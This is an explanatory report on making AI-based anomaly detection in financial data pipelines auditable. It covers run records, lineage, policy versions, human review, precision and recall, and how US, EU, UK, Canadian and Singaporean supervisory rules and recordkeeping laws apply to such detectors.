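# Making AI-based anomaly detection in financial data pipelines auditable: run records, lineage, policy versions and human review

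## What is being checked, and what has to be proved about the checks

A financial data pipeline is the chain of automated steps that carries data from source systems, such as a loan ledger or a price feed, to a model, a report or a regulatory filing. Banks, asset managers and other regulated firms run automated data-quality checks along this chain to test whether the data are complete, accurate, consistent and on time. Some of these checks rely on a detector, a statistical or machine-learning component that scores how unusual each record is. If the score passes a set threshold, the check flags the record for review, though the record may be correct.

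*50% of firms are using AI or ML to spot data quality* (Gould, 2025) is a trade-publication survey of ten major banks and asset managers. Five had used AI or machine learning to find data-quality problems in the past year, and three more were working on it. Firms that had found problems this way still fixed at least three-quarters of them by hand. The sample is very small, but it suggests that people remain heavily involved after software flags a problem.

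A data-quality check is a control, and a regulated firm must be able to show outsiders that its controls work. Auditors and supervisors often arrive months after the event, so they depend on whatever records the firm kept at the time.

A hypothetical bank loads 200,000 loan records every night into the system that produces its capital report, a filing that states how much capital the bank holds against the risks of its assets. Each record gives the borrower, the outstanding balance, the days past due, the value of any collateral and the risk weight, which is the percentage at which the loan counts in the capital calculation. One night, 100 of the records are wrong.

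Regulators have fined banks for errors in such records. The ECB (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found that J.P. Morgan SE had misclassified corporate exposures for 15 consecutive quarters and so applied a lower risk weight than the rules prescribe. As a result, the bank reported higher capital ratios than it should have, and its internal controls did not detect the problem in time. Penalties for this and a related breach came to €12.18 million. Metro Bank, a British retail bank, made a similar mistake with certain commercial loans. In January 2019 it announced a correction of about £900 million to its risk-weighted assets, according to the Bank of England's *PRA fines Metro Bank £5,376,000 for failing in its regulatory reporting governance*. Errors like these are hard for an anomaly detector to catch because they repeat in the same form across many loans, so a wrong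 record does not look unusual beside its neighbours.

### How records go wrong

Missing fields are the most obvious fault. Firms in the European Union must report their derivatives trades, with a current valuation for each open contract. ESMA's *Webinar 2024 Report on quality and use of data presentation* (2025), from the EU's securities markets regulator, reported that 13% of outstanding derivatives had no valuation at the end of 2024. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, gave the regulator's more exact figure of 12.63% and added that 16.19% of valuations were out of date. ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026) found that missing valuations, outdated valuations and blank maturity dates had all become less common since then. Outdated valuations are harder to find than missing ones because the field contains a number and passes any test for blanks.

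Duplicate records inflate totals even when each copy is correct in every field. If the invented bank loads one loan twice, the capital report counts that exposure twice.

Other faults show up only against a record's own history. *How to spot outliers* (Peysakhovich and Sieradzki, 2026) uses daily valuations of 183 credit-derivative trades at UBS and describes the main failures of valuation systems precisely enough to reproduce them. A unit error multiplies or divides a value by 100 or 1,000, for example when a decimal point moves or a currency is wrong. A frozen feed repeats the previous day's value, in the paper's tests for three days running. Drift adds a small error that grows each day for ten days or more. A sudden zero replaces the value with zero, though a zero can be legitimate for a trade close to maturity.

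Some records also have fields that are each plausible alone but implausible in combination. The Bank of Thailand receives more than 25 million loan records a month from financial institutions. *A scalable, explainable machine learning approach for granular-level credit dataset’s quality assurance* (Yodpinyanee, Nimitsurachat and colleagues, 2026) lists examples that the central bank's analysts had found: large loans to small firms, borrowing beyond the credit line, and loans whose accounting stage does not fit the number of days past due.

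In the kind of bank that Peysakhovich and Sieradzki describe, the valuation engine feeds market risk, finance, regulatory capital and internal audit, often with no standard check on the output before it goes out. An undetected error then reaches all four at once.

### Three kinds of check

A fixed rule states a condition the data must meet, such as that a balance is never negative, that a loan identifier occurs once, or that the file holds between 195,000 and 205,000 rows. Anyone can read the rule and repeat the test by hand.

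Statistical tests derive the limit from the data. A common one, the robust z-score, divides a value's distance from the median of past values by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of past values from that median. Suppose a balance has a median of 10,000 and a median absolute deviation of 200. A new value of 12,000 scores about 6.7, and a check with a threshold of 5 flags it.

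Learned detectors look at many fields together. Isolation Forest, one of the most widely used, repeatedly splits the data at random points on random fields and counts the splits needed to isolate each record. Unusual records need fewer splits. The IFC's *Leveraging Machine Learning to Enhance Credit Data Quality* reports that Brazil's central bank turned to learned methods for its loan register because z-scores and similar tests had shown limits on large, multidimensional and changing data.

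Learned detectors supplement rules rather than replace them. The Bank of Thailand runs its validation rules first and uses the detector as a second check. Rules can catch errors that detectors miss, such as frozen feeds. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki planted frozen values in the UBS data, and all six of their statistical and machine-learning methods missed every one, because a value that was normal yesterday still looks normal today. A simple rule that compared each value with the previous day's caught them all. That perfect result is partly due to the set-up, because the rule tests for exactly the error the researchers planted. The rule would also need adjusting for the loan file, where many balances correctly stay the same between payment dates.

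### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a check performs. Recall is the share of wrong records that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged records that are wrong. The invented bank's detector flags 80 of the 100 wrong records and about 1,000 (0.5%) of the 199,900 good ones.

| | Wrong records | Good records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | about 1,000 | about 1,080 |
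| Not flagged | 20 | about 198,900 | about 198,920 |
| Total | 100 | 199,900 | 200,000 |

Recall is therefore 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is 80 out of 1,080, or about 7.4%, so reviewers will clear roughly 12 or 13 good records for every wrong one they find. Precision is low mostly because errors are rare. If 1,000 records in the file were wrong and the detector behaved in the same way, it would flag 800 wrong records and 995 good ones, and precision would rise to about 45%. So precision measured on a test set with many errors will overstate the detector's precision on a real file with few.

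Accuracy, the share of all records that a check classifies correctly, is no use here because a check that flagged nothing would still classify 99.95% of the records in the loan file correctly.

### A layered design from BlackRock staff

In December 2025, Saini, Jain and colleagues at the asset manager BlackRock published *A Unified AI System for Data Quality Control and DataOps Management*, which describes a system that combines rules, statistical tests and learned detectors in three layers.

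Central checks run immediately after data enter the firm. They test for what every user needs, which is the right columns and formats, no duplicates, and all mandatory identifiers. For the loan file, the bank would count the rows and look for repeated loans at this stage.

Model-level checks run later, inside each model's pipeline, and depend on how that model uses the data. Saini and colleagues give the example of a bond-pricing model that raises a breach when the average gap between corporate and government yields moves outside a set tolerance, even though the data passed the central checks. A check in the invented bank's capital model might compare each loan's risk weight with the type of borrower.

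Output checks examine the model's results before other systems use them. One model's output is often another model's input, so checking it protects both models. For example, an overnight jump in total risk-weighted assets with no matching change in lending would be a reason to stop the capital report.

The layers work as gates. Each data or model job triggers a check job, and the next job starts only if the checks pass or a person signs off the breach as a false alarm. Severe breaches halt the pipeline, while lesser ones send a notification and let it continue.

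Two features of the design matter a good deal to an auditor. Thresholds are stored in configuration files that the system loads as it runs, so staff can change them without releasing new software. As a result, the checks can behave differently on two nights even when the code is identical. The system also fills in missing values before it runs any rule, statistical test or detector. It logs the rate of missing values separately, but an auditor still has to know whether a given check read the file as it arrived or after filling.

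Saini and colleagues conclude that their system improves auditability through "immutable run metadata, lineage, and policy versioning". The phrase packs three kinds of evidence into a few words:

- Run metadata are the stored facts about a run, meaning one execution of a set of checks on one version of the data. A full run record covers the inputs, the code, the detector, the policy version, the results and the times.
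- Lineage is the record of where a value came from, what transformed it and where it went.
- Policy versioning gives each approved state of the policy an identity and a period in which it applied. The policy here is the collection of settings that decide what the checks examine, what they flag and what happens next, including thresholds, severities and exceptions.

The paper gives a good list of requirements but only a thin description of a working system. It shows a status file with the outcome of each check and notes that one of the open-source tools supports version-controlled rules. It gives no mechanism for making the metadata immutable, no method for recording lineage and no scheme for identifying policy versions. Its detection tests, which use public data, provide no evidence about auditability.

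### The questions an assurer must be able to answer

An assurer is anyone whose job is to judge the control independently, such as an internal auditor, an external auditor or a supervisor. Supervisors' written expectations vary, but an assurer should be able to answer seven questions about any past day from the firm's records.

1. Which data did the checks cover?
2. Which detector scored them?
3. Which policy was in force?
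4. What did the checks flag?
5. Who decided what to do about each flagged record, and for what reason?
6. What did the checks miss?
7. Can the assurer trust the record that supplies these answers?

Run records, lineage and policy versions provide much of the evidence needed to answer the questions about data, detector, policy and flags. They don't cover the reviewers' decisions or the missed errors, which need separate evidence.

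Even coverage is easy to get wrong. The UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro Bank concerns a system that screened transactions for money laundering, but the failure could occur in any pipeline. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the nightly extract left out the account record. The monitoring system then rejected that customer's transactions until the account was next updated. The error lasted about three years and kept more than 46 million transactions out of the system. Together with other faults in the feed, it left over 60 million transactions, worth more than £51 billion, unmonitored between 2016 and 2020. The FCA fined the bank £16.7 million.

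Nobody at Metro Bank had been comparing the records that left the source with those that reached the monitoring system. The bank eventually added a daily check that records received plus records rejected equalled records sent. The invented bank needs the same check for its 200,000 loans, because its 80% recall is measured only on the records that arrive and gives no evidence about any that are lost on the way.

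The same notice gives an example of a firm that could not reconstruct its decisions. Junior staff had seen the rejected records as a serious issue, and in January 2018 a steering group agreed to review them, but the final minutes omitted that decision. Staff raised the matter with senior colleagues again later that year, and the FCA understood that the bank had no formal record of this. For a flagged loan, the equivalent record is the disposition, which states the reviewer's decision and the reason for it.

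Reviewing flags doesn't reveal the errors that the check missed. Once reviewers have worked through the 1,080 flags, the invented bank knows that 80 of the flagged records were wrong, and it can calculate precision. It doesn't know that 20 more wrong records went into the capital report. A night with 2,000 missed errors could produce the same review results. To measure recall, somebody has to know in advance which records are wrong. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki had no verified failures in their production data, so they planted artificial ones. Yodpinyanee and colleagues used five kinds of anomaly that analysts had already identified in real loans. Either approach measures recall only for the kinds of error that someone has already thought of, so recall on a live file may be lower.

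The last question, about trust, applies to every answer above it. If the person who sets a threshold can also edit last month's run record, the record is weak evidence. Firms usually can't make records immutable, because an administrator with enough access can alter or delete most things. A more modest standard is that records be tamper-evident, which means that an assurer can detect a later change, though someone may still be able to make one.

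## Deciding whether the detector is a model under supervisors' guidance

Bank supervisors expect more of a quantitative model than of ordinary software. Under a practice called model risk management, banks keep a list of their models, have independent staff test them before use, and track how well they perform afterwards. If the invented bank's detector counts as a model, this practice determines much of the evidence an assurer will look for. Otherwise, the bank has to decide for itself what evidence to keep.

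In the United States, the main text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. It replaced SR 11-7, which US banks had followed since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC published the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and withdrew its handbook booklet on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. A bank whose internal policy still cites any of the replaced or withdrawn documents needs to update that policy.

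### Four components and one definition

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method or system that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from input data. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. In a footnote, they also exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking a series of actions on its own. They exclude these because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI model.

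SR 11-7 defined a model more broadly. It didn't require a model to be complex, and it included mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions as well as statistical, economic and financial theories. The change matters most for simple statistical tests.

Suppose the invented bank runs four components on its loan file.

| Component | Task on the loan file | Status under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Null check | Flags a record with a blank balance or risk weight | Outside, as a fixed rule |
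| Robust z-score | Flags a balance far from its own past values | Borderline: statistical but very simple |
| Isolation forest | Scores each record across many fields at once | Probably inside, as non-generative machine learning |
| Language-model checker | Compares the record with the loan agreement and describes contradictions in words | Outside, as generative AI |

The null check is easy. A field is blank or it isn't, and no theory is involved.

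The z-score is harder to classify. It uses statistical theory, because the constant 1.4826 scales the median absolute deviation to match the standard deviation of normally distributed data. But the calculation fits in a spreadsheet cell, and few people would call it complex. A bank could reasonably treat a single test on balances as outside the definition of a model. It is harder to justify treating several hundred such tests as simple arithmetic when the software recalculates their limits every night. Either way, the bank should record its decision and the reason, since an examiner may disagree.

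It is safer to treat the isolation forest as a model. Once the bank sends high-scoring records to reviewers because they are more likely to be wrong, it is using the score as a prediction. The agencies also state that their principles apply to non-generative AI models. There is a weak argument for leaving the isolation forest out too, which is that its score shows only how unusual a record is and doesn't estimate anything financial, as a credit model does when it estimates the chance of default.

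The guidance excludes generative AI, so it oddly doesn't cover the language-model checker, which is the least predictable of the four. The bank still has to control the checker. According to the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool that the guidance doesn't cover. The footnote doesn't define "generative", so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies to a language model that reads a record and returns only a number. The bank can apply the guidance's principles to such a model either way.

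Vendors often sell all four components as one product, but it is better to classify each component separately and record how they connect. Classifying the product as a whole could take the isolation forest out of model risk management just because a language model writes the explanations for its flags.

Checks that fall outside the definition of a model can still matter to a model further down the pipeline. The agencies list input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk, and critical assessment of data quality among the ways to test a model. If the example bank calculates its capital with internal credit models, the null check's results are part of the evidence for assessing those models.

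### What follows if the detector is a model

How much work the bank should do depends on the detector's materiality, which consists of its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the portfolio. The agencies generally see more risk in models whose purpose is to help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk.

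The isolation forest scores all 200,000 loans on their way to a capital report, so both parts point to high materiality. Reviewers don't check the roughly 198,920 unflagged records, which go into the report because the detector gave them low scores. The bank is relying on the detector to miss very little, and that reliance makes it material. A bank might object that the detector only suggests where to look, without changing any figures, and that any error it misses would have been in the file anyway. This would be a fair point if reviewers also checked the unflagged records. The same software on a marketing list could be immaterial, and the bank might then only need to identify it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

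Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions and the limits of its data. The isolation forest depends on the large assumption that wrong records look unusual. The misclassified loans at J.P. Morgan SE and Metro Bank are the kind of error that breaks this assumption. Banks should also consider risk across models. If one detector screens the data for several capital and risk models, a fault in it can affect them all.

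**Validation** assesses whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. Part of this is checking conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design suits its purpose. For the isolation forest, a validator would ask why the developers chose certain fields, which past data they trained it on, whether those data already contained errors, and how they set the threshold. The agencies accept that theory may help little with some models and suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead. Comparison with simple rules is especially useful here because a one-line rule caught the frozen values that every detector in Peysakhovich and Sieradzki's tests missed.

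Validation generally comes before first use. If the need is urgent, the bank can use the model earlier, as long as it tells users about the model's limits and adds controls. For example, the invented bank could run the new detector alongside its old checks until validation is complete. Neither SR 26-2 nor the bulletin sets a fixed timetable for revalidation. The frequency depends on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes, so a detector that the bank retrains every month needs a different schedule from one that stays the same for a year.

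**Outcomes analysis** compares a model's output with what turned out to be true. For a credit model, the bank must wait months or years to see which borrowers default. For a data-quality detector, reviewers can establish within days that 80 of the 1,080 flagged loans were wrong, but the bank may never learn how many errors there were among the unflagged loans. A bank that reports only its review results has therefore done only part of the analysis. Later corrections to the loan ledger and tests with planted errors can supply some of the missing information.

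**Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change. If the bank launches a new type of loan, the isolation forest may flag hundreds of correct records because they are new. Missed errors are harder to notice. If a faulty source system has been producing the same error for months and the bank retrains the detector on data from those months, the detector will learn to treat the error as normal and flag fewer records. A drop in flags therefore deserves as much attention as a rise.

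These tasks require what the agencies call "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get things changed. The engineers who built the detector can test it, but someone outside their team should be able to question the threshold and have it changed. Internal audit evaluates whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, generally without repeating the validation.

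The **model inventory** is the bank's list of models in development or in use, with enough information to understand their risks individually and together. The agencies describe it as common industry practice and don't prescribe the fields. For the isolation forest, a useful entry would give the owner, purpose and current version, the files it reads, the reports that depend on it, its materiality, its known blind spots and the date of its last validation. The bank would do well to list the null check, the z-score and the language-model checker in the same place, marked as outside the definition of a model, so that an assurer who asks what checks the loan file gets a complete answer.

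**Vendor products** fall under the same principles, even when the vendor refuses to disclose its code, training data or method. The bank, or an outside party working for it, should still validate the product. That includes learning what it can about the design, development data and past performance, then monitoring the results in use. The most informative test of a closed detector is to run it on the bank's own loans, including some with known errors. If the contract lets the vendor update the detector without notice, the bank may be unable to tell later which version scored a particular night's file.

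The agencies write only briefly about documentation, saying that it helps to keep operations going, to track recommendations, responses and exceptions, and to manage fixes to models. They don't mention run records, lineage or policy versions in that passage, so a bank could follow SR 26-2 closely and still be unable to reconstruct what its detector did on a given night.

### How much force the guidance has

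The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. It generally does not cover smaller ones unless they have significant exposure to model risk, either because their models are numerous and complex or because their activities go beyond traditional community banking.

The guidance isn't legally binding on large banks either. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states instead that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. The joint text makes the same qualification in a footnote, under which supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

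An examiner therefore shouldn't criticise the invented bank merely for having no validation report on its isolation forest. But if the unvalidated detector let errors through and the bank filed a wrong capital report, the examiner could criticise the misreporting and the weak control behind it. Binding rules on records and regulatory reporting apply whether or not the detector is a model.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

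The gap that SR 26-2 left for generative AI lasted about six months at the federal level. In May, the law firm Goodwin interpreted an OCC risk report as a sign that guidance was coming, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. "Super Intelligence" is the current federal name for AI. The OCC adopted the term from an executive order and uses it for everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's future promise, so the framework isn't limited to unusually powerful systems.

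The document applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, since Bulletin 2026-13 already covers other models. For the invented bank, that makes it most relevant to the language-model checker. It has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars:

- Purpose: what the system may do.
- Risk: what happens if its output or action is wrong.
- Control: what prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions, including human review, data governance, privacy and cybersecurity.
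- Oversight: who monitors the system and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience: how the bank detects failures, contains them and recovers.
- Assurance: what evidence there is that the controls keep working.

All of them share the principle that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a basic rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents. Likewise, a simple script that fills blank risk weights in the loan file with a default value and releases the file could do more damage than a language model that writes notes for a reviewer.

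The OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of human control, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under human-in-the-loop control, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. Under human-on-the-loop control, the system acts without waiting for approval, while a person actively monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The right level of human control depends on the consequences, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and how easily the bank can reverse a mistake.

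The invented bank probably uses both kinds of control without naming them. If an analyst must approve each correction to the 1,080 flagged loans, those corrections have a human in the loop. No one approves the other 198,920 records individually, and they have a human on the loop only if somebody watches the run and can stop the capital report before it leaves the bank. An analyst who receives a summary after the bank has filed the report provides neither.

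According to Morrison Foerster, data governance may cover the quality, lineage, representativeness, access, retention and use of data throughout a system's life, and may extend to data the system creates, such as prompts, outputs, logs and feedback. This is a change for data-quality teams, because a null check produces a list of blank fields, whereas a language-model checker produces prompts containing borrowers' details, along with written opinions about their loans. The bank has to decide who can read that material and how long to keep it. It may also need the material to explain a past flag, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

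The OCC places documentation and auditability, one of the sixteen components, in the assurance pillar with testing, vendor risk, and internal audit and independent challenge. This makes documentation part of the proof that a control works, a stronger role than its administrative one in SR 26-2. For the language-model checker, that proof would have to include at least the model version, the instructions it received, the record it read, its answer and what the reviewer did next.

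The OCC's framework doesn't create new expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC wrote it as a resource for examiners and doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI, and examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate risk category. But Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such documents even though they aren't legally binding. A sensible bank will therefore read the list of things its examiner may ask about.

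The three federal agencies also promised in April to publish "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comments and often comes before new guidance. *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, an August post by the software vendor CIMCON, still described the request as something the agencies had signalled. Its publication remained unconfirmed in early December 2026.

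### The state examiners' playbook

State supervisors acted before the OCC. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released an AI Supervisory Framework for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to its press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

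State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them far below the $30 billion line, so the playbook covers many institutions that SR 26-2 mostly leaves out. It also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and giving firms more concrete expectations for documenting its use.

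If the invented bank had a state charter and $5 billion in assets, its examiner could therefore ask for documents about the language-model checker, even though the federal model guidance does not cover the tool and, in most cases, does not cover a bank of that size.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

Other countries define models differently, so the same component at an international bank may count as a model in one country but not in another.

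In the UK, supervisory statement SS1/23 sets out the expectations of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model is close to the old American one, but it allows qualitative output. The definition doesn't exclude generative AI, so it probably covers the language-model checker, along with the isolation forest and the z-score. The PRA also asks firms to consider applying relevant parts of the framework to complex rule-based methods that have a material bearing on business decisions. A large set of interacting rules might meet that description, but a single null check wouldn't.

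Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. OSFI names AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model, which also includes judgemental assumptions and doesn't require a numerical result. Both the isolation forest and the language-model checker easily meet this definition.

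The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk instead of extending a definition of "model". The consultation ran from November 2025 to the end of January 2026. The draft covers all financial institutions and includes generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Reliance is a useful addition for a detector, which matters mainly for the records that nobody else checks. MAS proposed a 12-month transition period starting when the final guidelines are issued, so a firm in Singapore should confirm that date before it plans its work.

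A bank that operates in several of these countries could keep one inventory based on the widest definition of a model and note which supervisors' guidance applies to each component. This would be simpler than keeping a separate list for each country.

### Is the lighter American approach better?

The case for the US approach is that supervisors shouldn't demand the same paperwork for every model. The OCC (2026) presented SR 26-2 as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and encourage risk-based examination. In 2025, it had already told community banks that they didn't have to validate models every year. This approach suits data-quality checks because a bank may run thousands of small statistical tests. If each one required a full validation, staff would have a reason to run fewer of them or to avoid better methods. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for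 regulating AI*, adds that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even without new rules.

Critics reply that flexibility leaves banks uncertain. American Banker's opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI for themselves, especially where agents are involved. Stanley (2026) grants in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the technology may be moving too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks must face its risks regardless. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

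Some politicians think the approach has weakened supervision. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was more concerned about AI-enabled threats than data quality, but the same policies would affect an examiner who found a poorly tested detector.

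For the loan-file checks, the lighter approach seems reasonable where the classification is clear. A validation report on a null check helps nobody, and a detector that screens a capital report needs proper testing whatever the guidance requires. The uncertainty matters most for the z-score and the language-model checker, which two examiners could classify differently. A bank can limit the resulting problems by writing a short decision for each component before it goes live. The decision should state what the component does, which definition the bank applied, why the component does or doesn't meet it, how material the component is and who approved the decision. The bank should revisit the decision when the component gains a new use or new powers, such as permission for the language-model checker to correct records itself.

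## Finding the binding rules on data, records and controls

US model guidance such as SR 26-2 applies to a detector only if it is a model. Most of the duties below apply to data, records or reports, regardless of whether the detector is a null check or an isolation forest.

The duties differ in how strictly they bind firms. A statute or regulation binds the firms it names, down to details such as a three-year retention period. A supervisory principle describes what a supervisor expects to find, and a bank can usually meet it in its own way if it can justify the result. Ignoring a principle can still lead to a penalty, because principles are often based on a broad legal duty, such as the duty to have adequate internal controls.

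To find the rules that apply, the example bank should first identify which legal entity uses the loan file and which report the file feeds into. The same file could support a capital report in the euro area and the annual accounts of a parent company listed in New York, and each is subject to its own rules.

### The Basel principles and the ECB's guide

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), known as BCBS 239, after the financial crisis exposed how slowly many banks could add up their risks. The Committee has no power to bind banks, so the principles aren't law, and national supervisors decide how to apply them. The Committee aimed them first at systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the wider financial system.

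Two of its demands apply directly to data-quality checks. Banks should reconcile risk data with their sources, including accounting records. They should also keep an inventory of the validation rules they apply to reported figures, and use exception reports to explain errors. For the loan file, the inventory would list the null check, the z-score tests and the isolation forest, with the purpose and threshold of each.

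The principles are still current. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter that adds no new expectations, reports that banks still struggle with lineage because of old systems, scattered data and constantly changing data flows. Suitable vendor products are also hard to find, and banks are only starting to use AI for this work.

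The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) is much more specific. It sets minimum supervisory expectations for the significant banks that the ECB supervises directly. It explains how the ECB applies national laws that implement the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, which requires sound governance and internal controls, but adds no new requirements. Falling short of the guide is therefore not itself a breach, but the ECB can treat it as evidence that the bank has breached the law. Consequences can include deadlines for repairs, higher capital requirements and sanctions. In severe cases, the ECB can remove board members.

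In a review that began in 2016, the ECB examined 25 significant banks and found that none fully followed BCBS 239. Many needed 40 or more working days to produce a monthly risk report. In the 2023 supervisory cycle, risk data and reporting was still the worst-rated part of banks' internal governance.

The guide covers internal risk reports, published accounts, supervisory reports and key risk models, so it applies to the invented bank's capital report. The ECB expects a complete and current lineage record at the level of data attributes (roughly, the columns of a table), from the point where the bank first captures the data through every extraction, transformation and loading step. The bank would have to show, for example, how the borrower type in the ledger becomes a risk weight, and how that risk weight enters a particular cell of the report. A diagram with one box for the loan ledger and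 another for the capital system wouldn't be enough.

This is a lot of work, but it is required only for the risk indicators in scope and their "critical data elements", the fields that directly or significantly affect those indicators. Balance, days past due, collateral value and risk weight would all qualify, but the borrower's telephone number wouldn't.

For data-quality controls, the ECB expects:

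- Checks from the source system through to the reporting layer, automated where appropriate, that cover at least accuracy and integrity, completeness and timeliness.
- Periodic reconciliation with the bank's sources and reports.
- Quality indicators with tolerance levels, and a documented process for breaches.
- A register of data-quality issues that gives each one's severity, root cause, remediation deadline and date of repair, with evidence. Material errors also need an estimate of their effect in figures.
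- Controls on manual workarounds, such as a second person's approval and an audit trail of overrides and sign-offs.

The bank can enter each fault in the register once, with its effect on risk-weighted assets, instead of making 1,080 entries for one night's flags. The 80 wrong records may come from a few faults. The dispositions of the individual flags support each fault's entry.

The ECB also expects an independent validation function to assess all of this regularly and internal audit to review that function. But the guide gives no method for measuring how many errors the checks miss.

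### SEC Rule 17a-4

Rule 17a-4 is a regulation of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. A banking group with a broker-dealer must follow the rule in that business, but it doesn't govern a bank's loan file. Its terms are a good benchmark for records that no specific rule covers.

The rule applies to the records it lists. It doesn't name data-quality run records, but they could fall under a broader item. *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, in the eCFR (a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of federal regulations), requires firms to keep the working papers behind a net capital computation for at least three years and some other records for six. An internal memo about a suspicious price could count as a business communication, which firms must also keep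 for at least three years. Firms must keep each compliance and procedures manual, with every update, until three years after they stop using it, so they would need to keep old versions of any detection policy written into one. A broker-dealer should note which item, if any, covers each of its data-quality records.

Broker-dealers that stored these records electronically once had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains the alternative that took effect on 3 January 2023, with compliance due by 3 May. A firm may now use systems that allow changes, as long as they keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also allow the firm to recreate the original record.

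That last condition requires more than tamper evidence. If somebody changed the threshold stored for a night in March, a tamper-evident record would reveal the change, but an audit trail that meets Rule 17a-4 would also let a reviewer recover the old threshold.

Whichever option a firm chooses, its system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. The firm also needs a backup or other redundancy, and must be able to supply copies that both people and ordinary software can read.

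Another paragraph of the rule covers reports used to look for unusual activity in customer accounts, which is close to what a detector does. Firms must keep these reports for 18 months or be able to produce them promptly on request. If a system change prevents a firm from reproducing a report in its original format, the firm may produce it from the historical data in the current system, along with a record explaining each relevant change. If the firm can't reproduce the report in any format, it must supply the parameters it used at the time and say how often it ran the report.

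The best evidence of what any detector, such as the isolation forest, flagged on a past night is the stored result. The next best is a replay with an explanation of later changes, and the old settings alone are the last resort.

### Sarbanes-Oxley section 404

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a US law passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the management of companies that file annual reports with the SEC, including many foreign companies listed in the United States, to assess each year whether their internal control over financial reporting is effective. The external auditor must also give an opinion on its effectiveness, but smaller companies and many newly listed ones are exempt from this second requirement.

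The SEC's rules require management to keep evidence, including documentation, that reasonably supports its assessment of the company's internal controls. Management can't call those controls effective if it finds even one material weakness, which is a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go undetected.

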